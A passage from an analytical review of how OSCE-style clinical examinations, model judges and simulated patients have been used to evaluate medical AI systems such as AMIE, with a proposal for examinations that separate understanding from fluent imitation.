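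The models gave the same score as the experts 27 to 44 per cent of the time and came within one point 67 to 87 per cent of the time. Coming within one point is a weak test, because a judge that gave every item a 3 would do so whenever the experts had given 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o's scores agreed almost perfectly across five repeats (0.98), so more runs would not have removed its errors.

The models did better on concrete behaviours than on items that needed finer judgement. Geathers and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 only had to decide whether a student had summarised the patient's history, and its agreement with human markers was 0.88. Automated marking is therefore easiest to trust for the simple items that a candidate can get right by being thorough, without thinking much.

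Clinicians can make a model judge's task more concrete by writing a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each case. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians did this for 823 encounters. The study evaluated an AI system that writes consultation notes, so it concerns accurate records, not questioning or diagnosis.

Each clinician first chose the best and worst of several notes. The researchers accepted a rubric only if a model using it scored the best note above the worst all three times it was applied. Only about half of the rubrics passed, which shows how hard it is to put a clinical judgement into words that a model will apply as intended.

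A model also wrote a rubric for each case, at a cost of about 2 cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. The researchers then measured how similarly different rubrics ranked the same ten notes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the early versions of the note-writing system, tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's and the model's. For the later versions, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and the model's.

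The model's rubrics caught up with the clinicians' partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less than before. Most of the later notes were so good that there was little difference between them to rank. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the model's rubrics also improved. The company that makes the system paid for the study and employs some of its authors. The criteria only add marks, so a note containing an invented drug allergy might lose very little.

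Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested newer judges on written answers to clinical cases, using 9,217 scores that physicians had given in earlier studies. They also trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on a few of the physicians' scores for each task. The table shows how often each judge's score was close to the physicians' score, meaning within one point on a five-point scale or within 10 per cent of the maximum on other scales. The last column shows how often physicians' scores were that close to each other.

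| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, difficult published cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, emergency patients | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% | 67% |
| Treatment decisions | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% | 77% |

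None of the three large models matched the physicians on every task, and a model that judged well on one task could judge badly on another. The widest gap was on the 19-point rubric, which gives credit for evidence for and against each diagnosis and so comes closest to marking understanding. An examiner therefore has to check a model's marks against doctors' marks on the actual stations. If they differ too much, showing the model a few marked examples may not be enough. This did not reliably help in either study, but training on such examples did.

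A judge that follows the physicians' standards faithfully can also give too many marks if those standards are too generous. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening words of cases and had PrecepTron mark its answers. In one case, GPT-5 was told little more than that a 63-year-old woman was increasingly tired. It suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency or depression. She had pernicious anaemia, which comes from a lack of vitamin B12, but the answer still earned at least 80 per cent of the marks on the 19-point rubric.

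In all four cases tested with that rubric, the score reached 80 per cent within the first 50 tokens of the case, or about 40 words. Four cases are very few, and PrecepTron may have been lenient. But a candidate that has read only one or two sentences has almost no evidence to reason about, so its marks must come largely from resembling a typical good answer.

Buckley and colleagues recommend releasing the facts gradually and giving credit for revising a first impression appropriately. In Maria's station, the examiner could ask for the most likely diagnosis after she describes the pain and again after she mentions her calf and the flight. A candidate who first suspected a strained muscle would earn marks for changing the diagnosis to a clot and saying which new fact prompted the change.

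## People and models in the role of the patient

A marking scheme that rewards well-chosen questions works only if the patient answers them according to the script. A patient who says too much lets the examinee earn marks without asking the right questions, and leaving out a symptom can make the case unsolvable.

### How people learn a case

A human simulated patient usually learns an opening statement to give every candidate and a longer list of facts to reveal only when asked about them. *Strengthening the planning and design of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* recommends that schools train these patients with role play and assess each one before the examination.

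*Simulated patients’ role-portrayal in the clinical skills part*, a study of the Swiss licensing examination, calls the training's two aims authenticity and standardisation. The portrayal must be authentic for the station to represent the work of a doctor, and standardised for candidates to face the same task and receive comparable marks. The aims can conflict because a real person in pain rarely answers a question the same way twice.

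Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, checked how closely people trained to play patients keep to a script. They filmed four stations of an examination in Alberta for doctors who had qualified abroad. There were 142 candidates, so the organisers ran several circuits in parallel and needed several people to play each patient. Physicians compared the films with the scripts.

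One patient was a young woman with abdominal pain caused by an ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb. On one of the six circuits filmed, the actor volunteered facts about the patient's main complaint in all six recorded encounters, while the actors on the other five circuits never did. All six actors volunteered some of her gynaecological history, which points towards the diagnosis, but one did so in every encounter and two only once. Candidates on some circuits therefore had an easier station. The study's accuracy totals don't show this difference because they count a volunteered fact in the same way as a correct tone of voice.

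Baig and colleagues cite more favourable evidence from Tamblyn and others, in which people's portrayals of patients were 93.4 per cent accurate overall and 79.4 per cent accurate for physical findings. People playing patients are a good but imperfect standard for judging AI patients.

### Why examiners use a model as the patient

If an examiner tests ten AI models on 300 stations each, in 20-minute conversations, people playing the patients would have to spend 1,000 hours in typed conversation. A model can play all the patients at once. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) describes human simulated patients as highly realistic but expensive to recruit, train and keep.

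According to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), the most common problems with model patients are that they share too much and behave too much alike. If a candidate asks what is wrong, a model playing Maria, the woman with the clot in her lung, might mention the sore calf, the long flight and the pill as well as her chest pain.

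Patients played by models also tend to be too cooperative. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* (2026) notes that developers usually make them truthful and willing, whereas real psychiatric patients may conceal or exaggerate their symptoms. A candidate who never meets such a patient does not have to earn trust or notice conflicting answers.

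A third problem is drift. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) describes AI patients that invent clinical details or change character during a conversation. If an AI patient invented a penicillin allergy and the marking scheme listed penicillin as the treatment, a candidate who sensibly avoided the drug would lose marks.

*The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients' questionnaire answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The individual answers differed in ways that were not visible in the distribution of total scores.

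Making a simulated patient more varied can also make it less faithful to its script. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, built a patient simulator that represents how a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. It started from a profile of two to five sentences and filled in the rest. Its behaviour varied more than that of three older simulators, but it scored 0.941 for agreement with the profile, while two of the older simulators scored 0.994 and 0.972. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees still gave it the highest average ratings for authenticity. Such variety is useful for practice, but in an examination, a patient whose history changes between runs is a different case each time. The examiner should therefore fix the facts of the case and let only the patient's manner vary.

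Students have sometimes rated model patients above human ones. In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, 20 medical students interviewed an AI patient and trained volunteers through the same text interface, which hid who was answering. They rated the AI slightly higher for keeping to the script, at 4.32 out of 5 against 4.08. *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education*, a systematic review, reports a larger advantage for the AI in emotional realism, at 4.37 against 3.74. These ratings come from a few students and cover only two cases, and the volunteers were not professional actors. The ratings also don't show whether a candidate would get the same mark with both kinds of patient.

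### The psychiatric intake study

In October 2026, Google DeepMind tested whether practice with simulated patients makes a model better at conducting a first psychiatric interview (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*). The researchers did not set out to test understanding.

The researchers began with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and had it interview simulated patients repeatedly. Another model marked each conversation, and the training made behaviour that earned high marks more likely. They then compared the trained model with the original, or base, model, giving both the same instructions.

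The human examination used 60 scenarios, including depression, psychosis, addiction and physical illnesses that look psychiatric. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients by typing. The same psychiatrist played a scenario for both models, in random order and at least 48 hours apart, without knowing which model was which. This produced 60 matched pairs, or 120 conversations. A separate group of 15 psychiatrists marked the transcripts, with one psychiatrist marking each transcript.

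The role sheets listed what the patient would share freely and what they would reveal only if asked directly or after the candidate had established trust. The researchers used psychiatrists instead of actors because the role required judging, at each turn, whether the candidate had done enough to be told the next fact.

The trained model got the higher mark in 46 of the 60 pairs. It averaged 3.04 on a clinical skills scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.32 for the base model. Its conversations were also longer, with a median of 60 turns compared with 8.

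Before each of the simulated patient's replies, a model assessed how well the candidate was conducting the conversation and updated two hidden settings: the patient's mood (such as anxious or frustrated) and how reliably the patient communicated (such as truthful, forgetful or playing symptoms down). The model then wrote a reply to match these settings. It had the patient's full profile, including the correct diagnosis, while the psychiatrists had only the role sheet.

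### Changing the marker, then the patient

Schmidgall and colleagues compared three versions of the examination on the same 60 scenarios. In the first, psychiatrists marked conversations with human patients. In the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the same conversations. In the third, Gemini marked new conversations with the simulated patient, four for each model and scenario. Only the marker changed between the first and second versions, and mainly the patient changed between the second and third.

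With simulated patients, the median length of the trained model's interviews fell from 60 turns to 16, while the base model's stayed at 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's scores rose by 0.23 and the base model's by 0.10, so the average gain from training grew from 0.21 to 0.34.

The simulated patients may have revealed their facts sooner, but the two settings also used different chat software, and only the simulation had a 60-turn limit. The researchers did not separate these effects. The trained model had another advantage because it had been trained on the same simulator, with a penalty for interviews of 30 turns or more. It may have learned to get facts quickly from this particular simulated patient.

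The correlations in the table show how closely the versions agreed about which scenarios went well.

| Versions compared | Trained model's scores | Base model's scores | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists and Gemini marking the same human-patient conversations | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Gemini marking human-patient and simulated-patient conversations | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Psychiatrists with human patients, Gemini with simulated patients | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

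The trained model did better on average in all three versions and in every clinical category, so changing the patient did not reverse the result. It did change the size of the gain and which scenarios improved. Across scenarios, the correlation between gains with simulated patients and gains with human patients was 0.14, so a scenario where training helped a lot with simulated patients was hardly more likely than any other to be one where it helped with human patients.

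Noise partly explains why the gains with human patients correlated at only 0.14 with the gains in simulated conversations. Even among the simulated conversations, the gains in one run correlated at only 0.41 with the average gains in the other three, so the correlation would have been about 0.4 if human patients had been no different from another run of the simulator. The uncertainty range around 0.14 runs from −0.12 to 0.40, so the human patients probably did make a difference, though a smaller one than 0.14 alone suggests.

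Gemini's marks for the trained model correlated between human and simulated patients at 0.62 for taking a psychiatric history, but at only 0.09 for communication and rapport. More than half of the model's simulated conversations scored at least 4 out of 5 for communication, which left little room to distinguish good conversations from better ones. Simulated patients therefore look more useful for testing what a candidate finds out than for testing how well it communicates and builds rapport.

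The scenario-level result is the most worrying one for an examiner who wants to test understanding. To find out whether a model can handle depression but not psychosis, the examiner needs to know how its performance varies across cases, and the simulated patients did not reproduce that pattern. They would also distort a decision based on a fixed pass mark, because a model could pass with them and fail with human patients.

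### How far the automated marker agreed with psychiatrists

The correlations between Gemini and the psychiatrists, 0.57 and 0.58, are moderate. They are hard to judge because only one psychiatrist marked each transcript, so the study has no measure of how well two psychiatrists would have agreed.

Gemini and the psychiatrists agreed less about which model did better. Gemini preferred the trained model in 55 pairs and the psychiatrists in 46. In all 14 pairs where the psychiatrists preferred the base model, Gemini chose the trained one. The two agreed in 68 per cent of pairs, but two markers who favoured the trained model this often would agree in 72 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was −0.14. Gemini's scores were almost tied in the five pairs where it preferred the base model, so the negative kappa reflects Gemini choosing the trained model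 nearly every time.

Gemini's marks also made the improvement look more consistent than the psychiatrists' marks did. The average gain divided by its standard deviation across pairs was 0.71 for the psychiatrists, 1.48 for Gemini on the same conversations and 2.11 for Gemini with simulated patients. Longer interviews may have influenced Gemini's marks, since its gains correlated at 0.41 with the increase in length, compared with 0.18 for the psychiatrists'. Gemini had also supplied the marks during training, and a judge used in training can favour a model that has learned what it rewards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna also gave the trained model higher marks on a larger set of 127 simulated scenarios, but the gain was 0.165 instead of 0.270.

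The human version is not definitive either. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that psychiatrists may act out textbook cases. Real patients could differ from the psychiatrists in ways that neither version of the examination would detect.

### Students with human and AI patients

Yanagita (2026) ran a similar comparison with human candidates, 48 fifth-year medical students at Chiba University Hospital in Japan. Each student interviewed a patient with depression and one with appendicitis, once with a physician in the role and once with GPT-4o in a text chat. Half the students met the human patient first, and at least three days separated the two conditions. Two specialists rated every interview.

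The students averaged 23.9 points with the human patient and 22.7 with the AI, and the difference was clearest in history taking and overall competence. They were about equally satisfied with both and said they took a more active part in history taking with the AI, so their impressions did not reflect their lower scores with it.

The human interviews were spoken and the AI interviews typed, so the difference may have little to do with who played the patient. *Utility of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Japanese Medical Interview Training*, an earlier pilot with qualified doctors, also found lower scores with AI patients and suggests that typing made it harder to show empathy. Language models always type in these examinations, so typing would not put them at the same disadvantage. In the DeepMind study, where both kinds of patient typed, scores were higher with the AI patient.

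A rough calculation from Yanagita's two averages, their standard deviations and the test statistic also suggests that students' scores with the two patients correlated at only about 0.07. Students in the same year are fairly alike, and two cases are too few to rank them reliably, so the correlation might have been low even if the same patient had been used twice. Still, these results give no evidence that candidates would rank in the same order with an AI patient as with a human one.

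### Real users and simulated users

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied people using a model for medical advice (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of illnesses to imagine having. The participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

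The models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when they received the full descriptions themselves. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, and did worse than people without a model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, users began with an incomplete description. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers.

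Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with GPT-4o, telling it to play a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. They also varied far less than people. The researchers ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, and in 26 combinations the simulated users chose the right course of action either every time or never.

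The simulated users' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios real users would find difficult. In choosing an action, real users scored only about 2 to 3 percentage points higher on scenarios where simulated users scored 10 points higher. In naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

Unlike in an OSCE, the user led the conversation and gave the final answer. The three models, tested in 2024, are also old. Still, two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. An examination can easily miss this weakness, because a simulated patient who always gives the same neat description would probably have received only one of those replies.

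### Stations written by models

Besides playing the patient, a model can write the case. Joseph-Delaffon, Desgrouas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing large language model generative artificial intelligence variability*, gave five models a textbook chapter on jaundice in newborn babies and the French national guidelines for OSCEs, and each model wrote six stations. Experts found few factual errors, but the stations covered too narrow a range of situations and communication skills. Only ChatGPT 5.1 included all three categories of newborn jaundice, and its stations needed the most revision. The researchers concluded that no model was ready to write stations for a real examination without expert supervision.

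Similarity between stations is a particular problem when an examiner needs hundreds of them. In *CaseWeaver*, Qu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had several systems write 20 cases of heart attack, 20 of diabetes and 10 of bowel cancer. On a diversity scale from 0 to 1, two models that simply planned and wrote each case scored 0.265 and 0.302. A system that first varied the patient's background and the severity and course of the disease, then built the evidence around them, scored 0.618. The scale does not measure medical accuracy, and models rather than clinicians tested whether the cases could be solved.

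Writing scenarios to a blueprint can ensure some variety. For the psychiatric study, Schmidgall and colleagues divided the subject into eight areas and four levels of difficulty, and produced four scenarios for each of the 32 combinations. A panel of 54 psychiatrists then reviewed the 128 scenarios, with three psychiatrists assigned to each. In the first round they approved 89, sent back 38 for changes and rejected one. Eleven of the 38 needed a second revision.

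The reviewers checked, among other things, whether a real patient would plausibly hold back the hidden facts and whether the marking scheme named the fact a candidate had to discover. An item such as "asks about sleep" was too vague. An acceptable item required the candidate to establish that the patient slept only one or two hours a night and still felt fully rested, which can be a sign of mania.

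## Language models that have sat clinical examinations

The fullest use of the OSCE format on an AI system is a series of studies of AMIE, which Google trained for diagnostic conversations. Google's researchers wanted to compare AMIE with doctors and did not set out to test understanding. But they used many stations, human actors and expert markers, so their studies are good evidence of how much such an examination can reveal about an AI system.

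### AMIE's first examination

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios, of which 75 came from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the UK. The UK scenarios were published sample cases for PACES, the physicians' examination in which McManus and colleagues measured how strict or lenient examiners were. Twenty people with OSCE experience, including medical students and nurse practitioners, played the patients.

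Each patient had two typed consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order. The actors playing the patients did not know which was which, and both candidates were told not to reveal whether they were human. After each consultation, the candidate listed three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and recommended tests, treatment and follow-up. Three specialists, from a pool of 33, then marked both consultations. They had the scenario and the correct diagnosis but did not know who had conducted each consultation.

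AMIE's first diagnosis was right significantly more often than the doctors'. It was also more accurate when the researchers counted anywhere from the first two to the first ten diagnoses, though the longer lists favoured AMIE because the doctors named only 5.36 diagnoses on average. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly on the other two measures, which covered invented facts and referral to a video or face-to-face appointment.

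AMIE had far more practice at this kind of consultation than the human doctors, who had two pilot sessions. Google built it on PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, and trained it partly on conversations between copies of itself. One copy played the patient, a second played the doctor, and a third decided when the consultation was over. A fourth, which was given the diagnosis, criticised the simulated doctor, which then repeated the consultation. Each round of training produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions, and the researchers removed those in which the simulated doctor did not reach an accurate diagnosis.

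In a follow-up experiment, Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked it for a diagnosis. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those it had made from its own consultations, and more accurate than the doctors'. AMIE therefore gathered facts about as well as the doctors did and interpreted them better. By contrast, the newer general-purpose models that Ravenda and colleagues tested lost most of their marks by failing to gather evidence.

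The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a model marked the diagnoses, although its marks agreed fairly closely with the specialists' in the main experiment. Second, the cases may have been too easy to diagnose. When the researchers cut the conversations short, AMIE needed only about the first ten turns to reach its usual accuracy, whoever had asked the questions. If the opening exchanges are enough for a diagnosis, a candidate can succeed by recognising a typical case, and the later questions add little evidence about its reasoning.

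### One marker or three

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), Google's earlier preprint of the study, used 149 scenarios, and only one specialist marked each pair of consultations. AMIE was ahead on 28 of 32 specialist measures, compared with 30 in the later version, so the main result barely changed.

In the preprint, AMIE's diagnoses were at least as accurate as the doctors' in every specialty. In the published article, this was no longer true of the group that combined obstetrics, gynaecology and urology. Both versions had 15 scenarios in this group, because the ten added scenarios were all in other specialties. The most likely explanation is that three specialists voting on each diagnosis reached different verdicts from one specialist alone. A result based on 15 cases and a single marker may therefore be an unreliable guide to which subjects a model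 understands.

### Three visits to the same patient

A candidate can sometimes get a diagnosis right by association, because it is a short answer. But treating somebody over several months requires revising the plan when a drug fails or a test result is unexpected. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) examined a new version of AMIE on 100 patients, who each came back twice. The article appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, but the examination took place in November 2024 and AMIE was using Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

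| | Diagnosis study | Management study |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 159, one visit each | 100, three visits each |
| Doctors | 20 | 21 |
| Patient actors | 20 | 21 |
| Specialist markers | 33 | 30 |
| Markers per consultation | 3 | 3 |

The same actor played a patient at all three visits, for both AMIE and the doctor. The visits were a day or two apart, but represented gaps of a few weeks or months in the story. Doctors could take notes and reread the earlier conversations. Both AMIE and the doctors could consult 627 clinical guidelines. AMIE used a second program to search the collection, read about six guidelines at a time and draft a treatment plan while the first program talked to the patient.

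The specialists considered AMIE's overall plan appropriate for 95, 96 and 98 per cent of patients at the three visits, compared with 72, 80 and 81 per cent for the doctors. The gap was wider for precision, with 96 per cent of AMIE's treatment recommendations at the first visit precise enough, compared with 62 per cent of the doctors'. A precise recommendation for an antibiotic names the drug, the dose and how long to take it. A doctor who types "prescribe an antibiotic" may know these details but not bother to write them, so this measure is weak evidence that AMIE understood treatment better.

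Specialists and actors also rated ten aspects of managing an illness, such as weighing treatments against each other and adjusting the plan over time. Typically, AMIE and the doctors tied in about half of the comparisons, with AMIE winning 47 per cent and the doctors 7 per cent.

The article gives the wrong probability for one of its results. At the second visit, the specialists approved AMIE's follow-up advice for all 100 patients and the doctors' for 97, and the article puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at less than one in a thousand. That is too low, because the two differed on only three cases, and three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. The authors found the error when a referee queried a similar figure. Their corrected table, which *Nature* published with the referees' reports in the *Peer Review File*, gives 0.30, but the old value is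 still in the article. None of the main conclusions depends on it.

### Images and supervision

Two further AMIE studies from 2025 extended the format. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, Saab and colleagues let patients send skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents during the chat. Across 105 scenarios, specialists rated AMIE above primary care doctors on 29 of 32 general measures and on 7 of 9 measures about the images and documents. A candidate in this format has to connect what it sees with what the patient says, so a memorised interview is less useful.

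Vedadi and colleagues, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, prohibited AMIE from giving patients individual medical advice. It took the history and sent a summary, a diagnosis and a plan to a doctor, who could change them before the patient saw anything. In 60 scenarios it did better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who worked under the same restriction. This arrangement is probably closer to how hospitals would use it, but the final decisions are poor evidence about the model itself because the supervising doctor may have corrected its mistakes.

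### MedQA-CS

AMIE is a specialised system that outsiders cannot easily examine. *MedQA-CS*, which Yao and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024, is an OSCE-style test for any language model. A model can take it as either the medical student or the examiner who marks the student. Yao and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

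The test was harder for the models than MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, so it helps tell strong models apart once they all score close to the maximum on written questions. The added difficulty does not make it a better measure of understanding, because a task can also be hard when its instructions are long or its format is unfamiliar. A model that performs well as the student but marks badly as the examiner has the kind of gap that Mancoridis and colleagues found when models misjudged their own examples.

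### What the AMIE studies measured

Marking is a strength of the two *Nature* studies. Three specialists judged every consultation, and in the management study their agreement had a kappa above 0.6, which is usually classed as "substantial" or better. Agreement between markers does not show how AMIE would do with other patients, however.

Neither article gives a generalisability coefficient, which would mean nothing for a single candidate, but the results allow an estimate of AMIE's failure rate. The specialists rejected five of its 100 overall plans at the first visit, so the true failure rate for patients of this kind is probably between 2 and 11 per cent. This estimate is fairly precise by the standards of clinical examinations because it is based on 100 different patients.

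Each doctor saw about eight patients in the first study and about five in the second, far too few to judge any of them individually. The results therefore compare AMIE with the average of a mixed group. Some of the doctors may have been better than AMIE, but we couldn't identify them from these examinations.

AMIE also had only one consultation with each patient, so if it mishandled a case of asthma, the researchers cannot tell whether it would do so every time.

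Percentages also don't show which patients each candidate failed. The authors gave the counts, which do show this, in their reply to a referee's question about statistics. The table shows four of the measures at the first visit.

| Specialists' verdict | Both passed | Only AMIE | Only the doctor | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 70 | 25 | 2 | 3 |
| No significant error | 87 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
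| Right tests recommended | 65 | 18 | 7 | 10 |
| Right treatments recommended | 60 | 27 | 6 | 7 |

AMIE recommended the right treatments for 87 per cent of patients and the doctors for 66 per cent, but for six patients only the doctor did. Those six cases are more useful to an examiner than the 60 that both got right. A common feature among them, such as two illnesses whose treatments conflict, would suggest a subject that AMIE had not understood, while without one AMIE's errors might be slips.

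Errors are harder to trace across visits. The specialists found a significant error in ten of AMIE's 300 plans and 30 of the doctors'. The totals don't show whether AMIE's ten involved ten different patients or as few as four. This matters because a candidate who makes a mistake at the first visit and keeps it after seeing the test results has a more serious problem than one who corrects it.

Neither study had an examiner who questioned AMIE about its reasoning. The management study came closer, because after each visit both candidates answered written questions about what other plans would be acceptable, why they had chosen theirs, whether they had departed from a guideline on purpose, and how the patient would fare with and without treatment. The last question tests something like one of the abilities on Hills's list, which is to say what would be different if one fact changed. But a language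 model can write a plausible paragraph about the prognosis of almost any disease, and nobody followed up vague or suspicious answers. Every candidate got the same questions.

### Objections and replies

**Typing puts doctors at a disadvantage.** A chat window removes the tone of voice and facial expressions that doctors normally use, and that AMIE was not trained to use. Tu and colleagues accept this and say that their study does not represent ordinary practice, including consultations by telephone or video. They chose text because most people use language models that way. Liévin and colleagues add that sound and video would make it much harder to hide which candidate was the machine.

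The objection weakens the claim that AMIE is better than doctors far more than it weakens the evidence about AMIE itself. AMIE's 95 appropriate plans would still be appropriate even if the doctors had done very well by video. Its empathy ratings are less secure, because AMIE wrote much longer and more neatly arranged replies than the doctors, and Tu and colleagues admit that this may have made it look as if it had taken more trouble. The difference may also have shown some of the actors and specialists which replies came from AMIE.

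**The doctors may have been a poor standard.** The researchers who ran the management study showed the referees two complete cases. One referee, a physician, was disturbed by a consultation about rheumatoid arthritis in which the doctor gave a diagnosis without asking anything further, and colleagues who saw it agreed. The researchers replied that they had picked the two cases to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides, and that doctors do vary. This is fair, but we don't know how many of the other 98 consultations were like that one. The researchers later released AMIE's conversations for every scenario, but the doctors' conversations are available only for those two.

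The guidelines were a further handicap for the doctors, who worked in Canada and India, because they were British. Liévin and colleagues note that the doctors could read them for as long as they liked after each consultation. Even so, a program that can read several guidelines in about a minute has an advantage when specialists give marks for following them. A plan can match a guideline because the candidate understands the treatment or because it copied the right paragraph. Looking things up was not enough on the study's separate test of 600 questions about medicines. With the drug information available, AMIE got only 58 per cent of the harder questions right, while the doctors got 48 per cent.

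**The scenarios may resemble the training material.** The first study's 14 British cases were on a public website. More importantly, AMIE had practised on cases covering thousands of conditions, which a model had composed from typical descriptions, so it had probably seen most of the diseases in the examination. According to the management study, the 20 scenarios used to adjust the system were separate from the 100 in the examination, but the test cases may still have been as typical as the practice ones.

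A referee objected that the case of Gurmeet, a patient with headaches, sweating and high blood pressure, was contrived. These are the textbook signs of phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases adrenaline and similar hormones, but the referee noted that the disease seldom presents so obviously. The authors replied that they had made the clues obvious deliberately, to test whether a candidate would recognise a rare disease that doctors must not miss, and that other scenarios were less clear-cut. Many did include patients who withheld information or had several diseases at once. Still, a model could name Gurmeet's tumour by associating the words for the three signs with the diagnosis.

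**AMIE can be right for the wrong reasons.** The management version writes notes to itself while it works. In one example, it noted that a patient taking the antidepressant escitalopram should be warned about the signs of heart attack and stroke, which had no bearing on the case. The final plan left the warning out. This did not reassure the same referee, who argued that if faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, it must sometimes lead to a wrong one, and asked how often this happened.

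The researchers did not know how common these errors were. They estimated that specialists would have to read more than 1,200 long sets of notes to find out, which they considered beyond the study's scope. They said that making AMIE cite guidelines reduces such errors, and they added the problem to the article's list of limitations. But specialists could have estimated the rate roughly by reading 100 sets chosen at random.

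**AMIE asks too many questions.** The referee also tried the system and found it slow. It asked question after question, "reminding me of a medical student without diagnostic abilities". The authors blamed the delays on shared computers. They conceded that AMIE's questioning can differ from an experienced physician's, but noted that specialists and actors who did not know which candidate was which had preferred its conversations. Both sides may be right. Hodges and colleagues found that experienced family doctors scored worse than students on checklists, and a marker who values completeness could likewise prefer the more thorough interview.

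**The examination may have tested the wrong thing.** Another referee asked whether AMIE needed its special training and second program. The researchers reran the examination with simulated patients and automatic marking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer general-purpose model, did substantially better at conversation than the AMIE of the main study, and AMIE's additional components hardly improved it. The researchers then toned down their claims. The automatic marks should be treated with caution. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a related test in which a Gemini judge preferred plans written by Gemini to the clinicians' reference plans between 75 and 95 per cent of the time. The supplement attributes part of this to a known bias of model judges towards text written by models.

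### An examination that could tell the difference

A fluent imitator would do well in much of the AMIE examination by asking the standard questions, responding kindly, recognising a typical case and writing a tidy plan. An examiner can keep the actors, specialists and random order but change the stations so that imitation is no longer enough to do well.

Gurmeet's case could have three versions. The first is the original, and the second changes only his job. In the third, his symptoms began soon after he started taking large daily doses of a decongestant containing pseudoephedrine, which he bought at a pharmacy and mentions only if the candidate asks about such medicines. The drug affects the body in much the same way as the tumour's hormones, so it could explain all his symptoms and signs. A candidate that goes by the three textbook signs will diagnose the tumour in all three versions. One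 that understands why the tumour causes those signs will ask what else could cause them, and will advise Gurmeet to stop the decongestant and have his blood pressure measured again.

An examiner then questions the candidate for ten minutes, asking what should happen to the patient's blood pressure once he stops the drug and what result would make the tumour a plausible diagnosis again. The examiner also makes one bad objection, perhaps that a decongestant cannot be to blame because it is sold without a prescription, and one good one, that the patient's blood pressure was just as high two weeks after he stopped. The candidate should reject the first objection and revise its opinion in response to the second. Specialists mark these answers separately from the consultation, so that a pleasant manner cannot make up for a confused explanation.

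Before the specialists mark anything, somebody should put both candidates' replies into the same plain format and cut the padding. The specialists could then judge the questions and the reasoning without knowing which candidate had written more. They should also mark the original conversations, since the difference between the two sets of marks would show how much AMIE gained from its style.

The examination also needs a candidate known to be an imitator. The examiner could give a weaker model a list of standard questions and a sympathetic tone, and have it choose its diagnosis from the patient's first sentence alone. If specialists rate this model nearly as highly as AMIE, they are giving high ratings for fluency. If it does well on the original cases and fails on the altered ones, the altered cases can detect imitation. Zimmermann and Kadmon checked human examiners in a similar way, using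 students with rehearsed performances.

The time required would be manageable. The first AMIE study took 318 consultations, or at most 106 hours of acting. Testing each model on 50 cases, with three versions of each case and three runs of each version, would take 450 consultations and up to 150 hours of acting, plus 75 hours of questioning. Those consultations would count as only 50 stations in the pass rate. The cases would have to be new, because the management study's 120 scenarios are now public.

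## What a score permits one to conclude about a model

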